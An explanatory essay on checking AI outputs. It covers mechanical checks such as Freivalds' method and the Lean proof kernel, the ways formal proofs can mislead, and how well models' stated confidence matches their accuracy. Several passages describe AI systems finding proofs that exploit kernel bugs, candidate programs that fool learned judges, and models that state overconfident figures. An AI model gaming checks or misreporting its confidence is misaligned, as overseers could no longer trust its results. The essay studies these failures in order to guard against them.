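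To apply the rule, the operator needs to know how often checks of a given kind find mistakes. Long and colleagues compiled a record of this from a model's earlier work. Whenever the model began a recheck, their system looked up similar cases and prompted it to move on if past rechecks had rarely changed anything. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

A recheck can leave a result unchanged because the result was right or because the recheck missed the mistake. The recheck had no value in either case, but a wrong result still needs a different kind of check.

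## Checks that do not rest on the reasoner's judgment

The equation whose only positive solution is 16 might have been x² − 13x − 48 = 0. Substituting 16 gives 256 − 208 − 48 = 0, so 16 is a solution. This check works whether the person who found 16 used a formula, guessed or was short of oxygen, because only a solution makes the left side zero. Substituting 15, for example, gives −18.

When a model judges a solution, someone has to measure how often it accepts wrong answers. Substituting an answer back into the equation needs no such measurement, because a wrong answer can't pass if the arithmetic is done correctly. A slip in the arithmetic could let a wrong answer through only if it turned a nonzero result, such as −18, into exactly 0. Suppose this happens with one wrong answer in 1,000, and other slips make the check reject 2% of right answers. A pass would then raise a credence of 0.95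 to 0.99995.

Substitution shows only that 16 solves the equation. It doesn't show that 16 is the only solution, and −3 also works, since 9 + 39 − 48 = 0. It also doesn't show that this was the right equation for the problem.

### Checking a product with coin tosses

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication in 1977. It can miss a wrong product, but we can prove a limit on how often this happens.

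A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, we take each row of A with each column of B, multiply the corresponding numbers and add the results. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left number of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the full product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program instead returns a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), in which the last number is wrong.

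The check tosses a coin for each column of C and writes the results as a column r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two always match. Here there are four equally likely columns:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
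| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

One round misses this error half the time, and no wrong product of any size can do better. To see why, let D be the true product minus C. If C is wrong, D contains at least one number d that isn't zero. Suppose d is in column j. When we multiply D by r, the row containing d gives:

d × rⱼ + s

Here rⱼ is the coin for column j, and s is the total from the other columns. Tossing all the other coins first fixes s. The result is then s if the last coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one is zero. C passes only if every row gives zero, so it passes with probability at most ½. With fresh coins each time, it passes k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for 20 rounds.

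Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Each round of the check takes at most three million, so 20 rounds take about 6% as many multiplications as redoing the work.

The bound gives a minimum credence for a product that has passed. The table compares a solver that is right 61% of the time with one that is right 1% of the time.

| Rounds passed | Solver right 61% of the time | Solver right 1% of the time |
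|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.9994 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.9999994 | 0.9999 |

After 20 rounds, it hardly matters how unreliable the solver is. The probability of catching an error comes from the coin flips, so it holds for every wrong product, whether the cause was a slip, a misunderstanding or an attempt to deceive. For the same reason, a second round is independent of the first, whereas a model that reviews an answer twice tends to miss the same mistakes both times. But the solver must not be able to predict the flips. If the check always used (1, 0), a program could put all its errors in the second column and always pass the check.

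The table's figures also depend on the checking program working correctly. If there is one chance in 10,000 that a bug makes it accept everything, credence in the weaker solver's answer can't rise above about 0.99, however many rounds the answer passes.

### Certifying one output

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checker receives a program, an input and the program's output, and may run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must almost always accept. If the output is wrong, the checker must reject it, except with a small probability that the user chooses. If the output is right but the program fails on some other inputs, the checker may accept or reject.

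The checker's acceptance certifies only one output, not the whole program, but that is what someone about to use the output needs. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to do much less work than the program, so that it can't just solve the problem again the same way.

A checker can use a program's own answers to test it without trusting them. Suppose a program is asked whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points, and it answers that they differ. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, renames its points at random, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks differ, a correct program will answer yes when the coin chose the first and no when it chose the second. If they are identical, the renamed copy doesn't reveal which network the coin chose, so the program will fail to give the expected answer half the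 time. A false claim that the networks differ passes 20 rounds about once in a million times.

Intel's faulty Pentium chip shows how useful a simple checker can be. In the best-known example, the chip divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Multiplying the chip's quotient by the divisor gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small. That check would have exposed the error even to someone who did not know the chip was faulty.

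When a model writes the test cases for a program, the check still rests on the model's judgment, because a computer compares the program's outputs with expected outputs that the model had to work out. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that test suites written by models in one attempt, without step-by-step reasoning, accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The models chose useful inputs but often got the expected outputs wrong. When the expected outputs came from a reference program instead, the tests still caught 94% of wrong programs. A new problem has no reference program, so the expected outputs need as much checking as the program does.

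### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Many mathematicians and AI companies use one called Lean. Its kernel, a comparatively small component, tests whether each step follows from fixed rules. One rule allows the step from "A" and "A implies B" to "B". The kernel applies it by comparing symbols, regardless of what A and B mean. The rest of Lean helps people and models find proofs, but the design doesn't require anyone to trust it, because the kernel checks the resulting proofs.

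Checking a proof with a kernel changes how doubt grows with the proof's length. A reasoner who gets each step right with probability 0.995 has a 61% chance of getting 100 steps right and almost no chance of getting 10,000 right. If the kernel is sound, it rejects any proof with a wrong step, so the number of steps no longer matters. The remaining doubt is mostly about the kernel, and the same kernel checks every step. A one in 10,000 chance that the kernel has a flaw on which the proof depends lowers our credence by 0.0001, whether the proof has 100 steps or ten million.

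Long proofs still take a lot of computing resources to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes running out of memory while trying to compile it and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic.

### What a checked proof can still get wrong

The formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, although no valid proof of it can exist. A misstatement that is true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

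Formal code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Someone who knows only that a paper in this release has Lean code should therefore have a credence of about 0.87 (252 ÷ 290) that the code states the main theorem. Reading the formal statement can settle whether it does.

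An expert can usually check easily that a formal statement is right, but not always. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but not against mistakes that would make it too weak.

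A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. A model translating a flawed argument can repair or replace it until Lean accepts the result. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement expresses it correctly, but Lean may not have checked the written argument.

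An author can also get an unearned result by adding axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Adding "0 = 1", for example, lets the author prove anything. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small Lean files, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Two of the tricks used an added axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms revealed them. Three others used misleading definitions that passed every kernel, including a separately written one, and could be caught only by someone reading the definitions.

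Serious attempts at a proof can also bring in assumptions through their definitions. In July 2025 Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, announced a Lean proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory and its "mass gap", with no added axioms and no placeholders. But the proof relied on four constants from a framework Washburn had developed. Checking that a proof adds no axioms doesn't show whether definitions built on such a framework describe the physicists' theory.

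The kernel itself can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain parts of definitions in which one data type is nested inside another. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example of the bug.

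The false disproof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. The version used was a week old and had a different bug, which its developer had already fixed. An honest mistake would rarely trigger two unrelated bugs, but a system that searches for anything the checkers will accept may find a proof that exploits both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

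Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, Machine Logic, 2026). He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Evidence for them appeared days later, when an AI system specialised in cybersecurity found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel. According to de Moura, the second checker nanoda caught all of them.

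Lean has since added four more kernels. Claude wrote one of them under close supervision and proved that it can't accept a contradiction, provided the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The compiler that turns this kernel into a running program may still have bugs, as de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The developers therefore made a version in another language, Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about the new one, so trusting the proof still requires some trust in the official kernel.

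Faults can also lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean cuts up text, which made a tick appear beside a bogus proof. Hardware can fail too, as the Pentium did. Running the check again on a different type of chip gives some protection, since the two chips are unlikely to have the same fault.

### What people had to judge about Yang–Mills

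In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The company gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts chaired by the physicist David Gross, and the committee withheld the material during its review. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the withheld material included 1,147 pages that the committee planned to release only after the Lean version.

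The committee didn't have to follow every step. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statement matched the standard ones, and whether the formal proof corresponded to the informal one. In their report of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explain that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

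OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A valid proof of a weak statement can also be satisfied by the wrong object, just as proving that a number is even and greater than 10 doesn't prove that it is 16. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The experts also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on, a problem no proof-checking kernel could have detected.

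The machine check reduced the task of verifying a very long proof to the much smaller one of checking whether the formal theorem matches Yang–Mills theory, which required people who knew what that theory is supposed to be. Confidence in the announced result should now depend mostly on how likely five experts are to have missed a mismatch, and hardly at all on how often OpenAI's system makes mistakes.

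### A proof checked by its authors

On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the least total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the number of links, without using random choices. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They carefully verified the proof themselves before simplifying and clarifying it.

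Any tree the algorithm produces is simple to check, because it has the lowest possible total weight exactly when every unused link weighs at least as much as each link on the tree's path between the same two points. This check certifies one output, as in Blum and Kannan's theory, but it can't show that the algorithm is fast on every network, which made the result important. For the algorithm's speed, readers rely on the proof and the people who checked it.

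Suppose we start with a credence of 0.5 that a proof like this is sound, and that each of three experts notices a fatal flaw 90% of the time and never rejects a sound proof. If they miss flaws independently, approval from all three raises the credence to 0.999. If they all miss the same flaws, it rises only to 0.91. We can prove both the error rate and the independence for Freivalds' coin flips, but we have to estimate them for experts.

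Later work can add evidence, because someone who has to rework an argument to improve it is more likely to find a flaw than someone who only cites it. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Bosagh Zadeh, 2026) adapts a central part of the construction and gives an algorithm that needs fewer than 5.824 cost comparisons per link. For comparison, two AI proofs of another long-standing conjecture appeared on the same day as the spanning-tree paper, both with Lean code. Aaronson says this certifies them well beyond the usual standard for a journal.

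### Where no such check exists

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) argue that checks that take little computation, are sound and are hard to game exist only in formally grounded areas, such as formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. No kernel can test whether a drug is promising, whether a legal argument will persuade a court, whether a translation has the right tone or whether a formal statement matches what its author meant.

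An unsound check also becomes less trustworthy when a system searches for answers that pass it. In a small experiment, Reddy and Karmakar generated many short programs for each task and kept the one that a check scored highest. When the check ran the programs, the share of test cases that the chosen program got right rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When the check was a simple learned judge that used only the programs' text, the share peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10. A larger pool of candidates was more likely to include a program that scored well with the judge but didn't work. In a larger version of the experiment, the share levelled off instead of falling. The false pass rate measured on ordinary answers may therefore be far lower than the rate for answers found by searching for a pass.

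Mechanical checks can confirm only part of many conclusions. The nurse can confirm the dose by dividing 180 mg by 12 kg, which gives 15 mg per kilogram, but the division doesn't show that the child weighs 12 kg. Similarly, a perfect check of the calculation in a scientific argument doesn't reduce doubt about its theory or model. If the argument concludes that an event has an extremely small probability, the remaining chance that the argument is flawed can still be larger than that probability.

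Where no mechanical check applies, an operator has to estimate the false pass rate from marked answers, and the number of marked answers limits how much confidence a pass can justify. To show at the usual 5% level that a check accepts fewer than one in a million wrong answers, the operator would need about three million marked wrong answers, and the check would have to reject them all. Freivalds' method achieves the same rate with 20 rounds of coin tosses and no marked answers.

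## How well AI systems' stated confidence matches their accuracy

When no mechanical check applies, an operator can ask the model how sure it is. The reply takes only a few tokens, but its usefulness depends on how often the model has been right when it stated the same confidence.

### Three measures of confidence

Suppose a model answers "408" when asked for 17 × 24. An operator can measure its confidence in three ways:

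- Token probability is the probability that the network assigned to the tokens of the answer.
- Agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer.
- Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the model reports, in words or numbers, with its answer.

A model's token probability for an answer, the share of repeated runs that reach that answer, and the model's stated confidence can differ widely. For example, a model might give "408" a token probability of 0.99 because it has just written "so the product is 408", but reach 408 in only 14 of 20 runs and state a confidence of 90%.

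Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether any of these numbers is a credence, or degree of belief. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean literally that it has a mental state that helps explain what it does. They find it plausible that models have such states but think the evidence is inconclusive. Some evidence for them is that a small separate network can use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a statement the model is processing is true. But that activity could carry information about truth without being a credence. A model's own reports are weak evidence, because it learned from human text how people talk about their confidence.

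Even if models have credences, the three measures may not reveal them. Stated confidence is sampled at random, so a model may output 75% in one run and 90% in the next. Agreement between runs depends on the temperature, which the user can change without changing the network. The network gives each token a score x, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to e^(x ÷ T). The odds between two one-token answers are therefore their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1 ÷ T. If the odds are 4 to 1 at temperature 1, the leading answer appears in 80% of runs. At temperature 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1 and it appears in 94%, while at temperature 2 they are 2 to 1 and it appears in 67%.

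Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 is the least arbitrary choice, because developers typically use it in training, but they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. Another problem is that token probabilities apply to strings of text, while credences apply to claims. A model that divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" may be unsure only of the wording.

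Whether or not the model believes anything, an operator can treat these numbers as instrument readings and check them against its record.

### Too confident on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared the stated confidence of 11 models with their accuracy on six sets of questions. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

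That average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right, but nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did better. The figure for the logic puzzles is the least certain because the researchers kept only questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which left 86 of 230.

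To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models also gave a probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for every guess, so the researchers could compare the two.

| Permitted error | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
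|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the hardest and easiest versions, the actual probability rose by 82 percentage points and stated confidence by only 46. Confidence that varies too little with difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if it is accurate on those in between. Psychologists have long observed this hard–easy effect in people. The effect means an operator can't correct these models by subtracting nine points from every confidence level they state, since that would make their confidence on easy questions even less accurate.

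The five reasoning models did much better on this test. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5% and their accuracy was 54.2%, while the six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. Researchers usually summarise such results as an expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. This error was 3.7 points for the reasoning models and 15.0 for the chat models. The reasoning models also differ from the chat models in size and training, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation.

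A model can have no calibration error and still state confidences that don't help identify its wrong answers, like a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days. Researchers therefore also calculate AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 0.5 for a model that always states the same confidence and 1 for a model that gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one.

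### What reasoning does to each measure

Two studies from 2026 report that reasoning makes models overconfident, but only one has good evidence. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 47 trick questions and varied how much it had to reason before answering. They report that calibration error was highest after brief reasoning, at 10.4 points, and lowest after the longest reasoning, at 1.5 points.

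These figures can't be right. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 25 points or more at every length, and calibration error can never be smaller than that overall gap. Overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another when we calculate the gap, but not when we calculate the error, which ignores signs. The gap itself shrank with reasoning:

| Instruction | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap |
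|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Try several approaches and check the work | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

The model became slightly more confident and much more accurate. Even this result is uncertain because only 42% of replies in the whole experiment were usable, and a model may be more likely to give an unusable reply when it is unsure.

The better evidence concerns token probabilities. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested models that answer questions about images. They measured how well each kind of confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, using a score that is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. These are their results for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures and diagrams:

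| Measure | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rose from 64% to 70% with prompting and was 80% for the version trained to reason, but token probabilities became useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

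Welch and colleagues explain this by the fact that a model writes its reasoning before its answer. In one of their examples, a model measures an object as 3 inches when the true length is 2. Once the model has concluded in its reasoning that the length is 3, the token "3" is almost certain to follow in the answer. The token's probability is high because the answer agrees with the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

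They tested this on questions that combine images with general knowledge. They hid every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This may also explain why a high probability on the answer became a sign of error in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model once reasoning was on.

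Agreement between runs avoids the problem because each run reasons afresh and can reach a different conclusion. But reasoning can also make agreement a worse measure of confidence. When a model identified breeds of cats and dogs, prompting it to reason halved the score for agreement, from 0.53 to 0.26, and slightly reduced accuracy. These scores also measure only how well agreement ranks answers, not how well calibrated it is.

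### Commitment and correctness

A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models didn't know about this choice when they stated their confidence.

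Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on the ranking score. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

We would expect some difference between how well confidence predicts a model's choices and how well it predicts correctness, even if the model were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in half of its answers and 60% in the rest, is right exactly that often, and withholds every 60% answer. Its confidence scores 1 for predicting which answers it withholds but only 0.70 for predicting which are correct, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and many of the 60% answers are right.

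Kumaran therefore ran a stricter test on the four models that didn't reason. He removed from each model's stated confidence the part that its token probabilities could predict. The remaining part still predicted what the model chose to do with its answer, with a median score of 0.64, but it predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance, with a median score of 0.49.

The same was true inside one of the models, Google's Gemma 4. A simple classifier used the model's internal activity just after it answered to predict whether it would later withhold that answer, with a score of about 0.94, and whether the answer was correct, with a score of about 0.66. Changing that activity in a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld answers. This bears on Keeling and Street's question because a credence is supposed to guide behaviour. Gemma 4 seems to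 have an internal state that guides its behaviour but is only loosely connected to whether its answers are correct.

These results look worse than those of Michael and colleagues, whose reasoning models' stated probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual ones. The tasks explain much of the difference. In the life expectancy test, a model can tell from the question how hard it is, because guessing within 20 years is easier than guessing within one. Kumaran used trivia and examination questions, where a model has to notice that it has misremembered a fact or made a mistake.

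The best measure also depends on the model. In the models without reasoning that Kumaran tested, token probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence did. In the reasoning models, stated confidence was better in four of the seven cases where he could compare the two, as we would expect if reasoning makes token probabilities less reliable.

Models express confidence less consistently in words than in numbers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" in 13 models' answers on 11 tasks. For each phrase, they calculated how often repeated runs did not contradict the claims it accompanied, and used that average to predict the rate for new claims. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 points on new questions from the same task and 26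 points on other tasks. An operator who knows what "likely" means in a model's answers about history therefore can't assume it means the same in its answers about medicine.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The newest commercial models they test, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, appear only in the work on commitment and wording, so the results don't show how often models this recent are right when they state 90% confidence.

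### A reward that favours honest reporting

Companies train reasoning models largely by rewarding right answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that this kind of reward doesn't discourage overconfidence. If a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward equals the probability that its answer is right, whatever confidence it states. With a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.60 on average whether it states 60% or 99%.

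Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from this reward. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the expected reward is:

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that the reward is highest when q equals p. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and about 0.21 by stating 99%. When q equals p, the reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

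Other penalties for dishonesty can remove this second incentive. If a logarithmic term replaces the Brier term, a right answer scores 1 + ln(q) and a wrong one scores ln(1 − q). For any given answer, the model still does best on average by stating its confidence honestly. But an answer given with an honest 60% confidence scores −0.07 on average, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0. Under the Brier version, the deliberately wrong answer also scores 0, but the honest one averages 0.36.

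The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With the reward for correctness alone, the model was right 63.0% of the time, with a calibration error of 37 points and a ranking score of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get the same calibration error and ranking score if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 3 points.

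The benefit was smaller on six tests unlike the training questions. On those tests, the calibration error was 40 points before training, 46 after training for correctness alone, and 21 after training with the Brier term. The Brier term also made the model less likely to give high confidence to different answers to the same question across repeated runs, such as 90% for 408 in one run and 80% for 398 in another.

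In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward in a different form and reduced the gap between average confidence and accuracy from 52 points to 5. They also trained a model to write the marker "uncertain" in the middle of its reasoning. Without the marker, a right answer earned 5 and a wrong one −2; with it, a right answer earned 3.5 and a wrong one 0. If c is the chance of being right, the average reward is 7c − 2 without the marker and 3.5c with it, so using the marker gives a higher average reward when c is below 4/7, or about 57%. After training, the marker appeared in 59% of wrong answers, up from 38%. A marker at the doubtful step can prompt the system to look up a fact before the model builds on a mistake, which a confidence stated at the end can't do.

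### Confidence before and after reasoning

According to *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a model's stated confidence estimates different things depending on when the model gives it. Before starting on a problem, the model can estimate only how likely it is to solve a problem of that kind, but once it has an answer, it can estimate whether that answer is right.

The first estimate is made before the reasoning happens, so it is an expected reliability of the kind Guess Calibration uses. The second draws on the reasoning itself, which Independence would exclude. An operator could use the first to decide whether to pass a problem to a stronger model, and the second to decide whether to rely on the answer.

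CALIBER trains a model to state an initial and a final confidence each time it attempts a problem. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right five times. The target for its initial confidence is 5/8, or 62.5%, in every attempt. The target for its final confidence is 100% in the five right attempts and 0% in the three wrong ones. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target, so the final confidence with the lowest average penalty is the share of similar-looking attempts that are right. For example, if tidy solutions are right 90% of the time and muddled ones 30%, the model should learn to state 90% after a tidy solution and 30% after a muddled one.

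Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several rewards and then measured the calibration error of its final confidence, in percentage points:

| Reward | Mathematics | GPQA (science) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | SimpleQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 16.2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 94.2 |
| Correctness and a Brier term | 2.9 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 43.7 |
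| CALIBER | 2.2 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 39.9 |

The results in the mathematics column are slightly too favorable for all three methods, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report. The Brier term accounts for most of the improvement. Stating confidence twice, with a matching target for each, produced a further large gain on GPQA and smaller gains elsewhere. When the researchers swapped the two targets, the error on TriviaQA rose from 11.1 to 25.6 points. For a 7-billion-parameter model, however, swapping them slightly reduced the error on mathematics.

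This training is still far from solving the problem. On SimpleQA, the model answered only about 5% of questions correctly, and even after CALIBER its confidence was off by 40 points on average. Training on mathematics had made its confidence more accurate in mathematics, but it still overestimated how many obscure facts it knew.

### Numbers a model hardly ever states

A reward can teach a model when to state a particular confidence level only if the model sometimes states that level. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three open models' answers to mathematics problems before any calibration training. All three models repeatedly stated a few high confidence levels, whether their answers were right or wrong, and stated confidence below 50% in fewer than one answer in twenty.

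The usual training method changes how often a model states a number by an amount proportional to how often it states it already. If π is the current probability of stating the number, the push towards it is:

π × (reward for that number − average reward)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right but outputs a confidence of 95% in 98 runs out of 100 and 50% in the other two. The average Brier reward is −0.25 for outputting 50% and about −0.45 for outputting 95%, so the reward favours 50%. But training pushes the model only weakly towards 50%, because it rarely outputs that figure. The push is the frequency of that output, 0.02, times the 0.198 by which its reward exceeds the model's average, or about 0.004. If the model output the two figures equally often, the push would be 0.051, about 13 times as strong.

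As expected, Wang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Damani's reward had 39.1% lower accuracy on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but only 9.7% lower average confidence.

To fix this, they first train the model on examples in the ordinary way, before the rewards begin. They have the model answer each question 50 times and set the confidence in each example halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that attempt, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average confidence is still 60%. They then select equal numbers of examples at every level of confidence. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it learns how to reason only from right ones.

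This preparation reduced the calibration error after training with Damani's reward from 14.5 points to 8.6 on mathematics, and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects. Accuracy rose slightly. The preparation also reduced the error with four other training methods.

### Whether confidence moves by the right amount

A calibrated model could still respond badly to higher-order evidence, such as a user's remark that its answer looks wrong. How far its confidence should fall depends on how often the user objects to wrong answers compared with right ones. Suppose a model has a well-founded confidence of 80%, so the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. If the user objects to every answer, the objection carries no information and the model should stay at 80%. If the user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an objection divides the odds by six, and the model's confidence should fall to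 40%. If that user doesn't object, its confidence should rise to 90%.

Some of the experiments above show how models respond to other evidence about their reliability. In the life expectancy test, stated confidence moved 56% as far as it should have when the task became easier or harder. The 7-billion-parameter version of CALIBER could compare its finished work with its initial confidence estimate. On subjects outside its training, it raised its confidence by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and lowered it by an average of 3.6 points when its answer was wrong. Both changes were in the right direction but small for a model whose final confidence on obscure facts was still off by 30 points.

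In these cases, the models responded too little, but they might not do the same when a person disagrees with them, because they may have learned to be agreeable. When Huang and colleagues asked early chatbots to review their reasoning, the chatbots sometimes ended up with worse answers, even though a routine request for a review is not evidence of a mistake. That experiment recorded changes in answers, not in confidence, and Michael, Kumaran, Finlay and their colleagues did not challenge a model's answers from outside.

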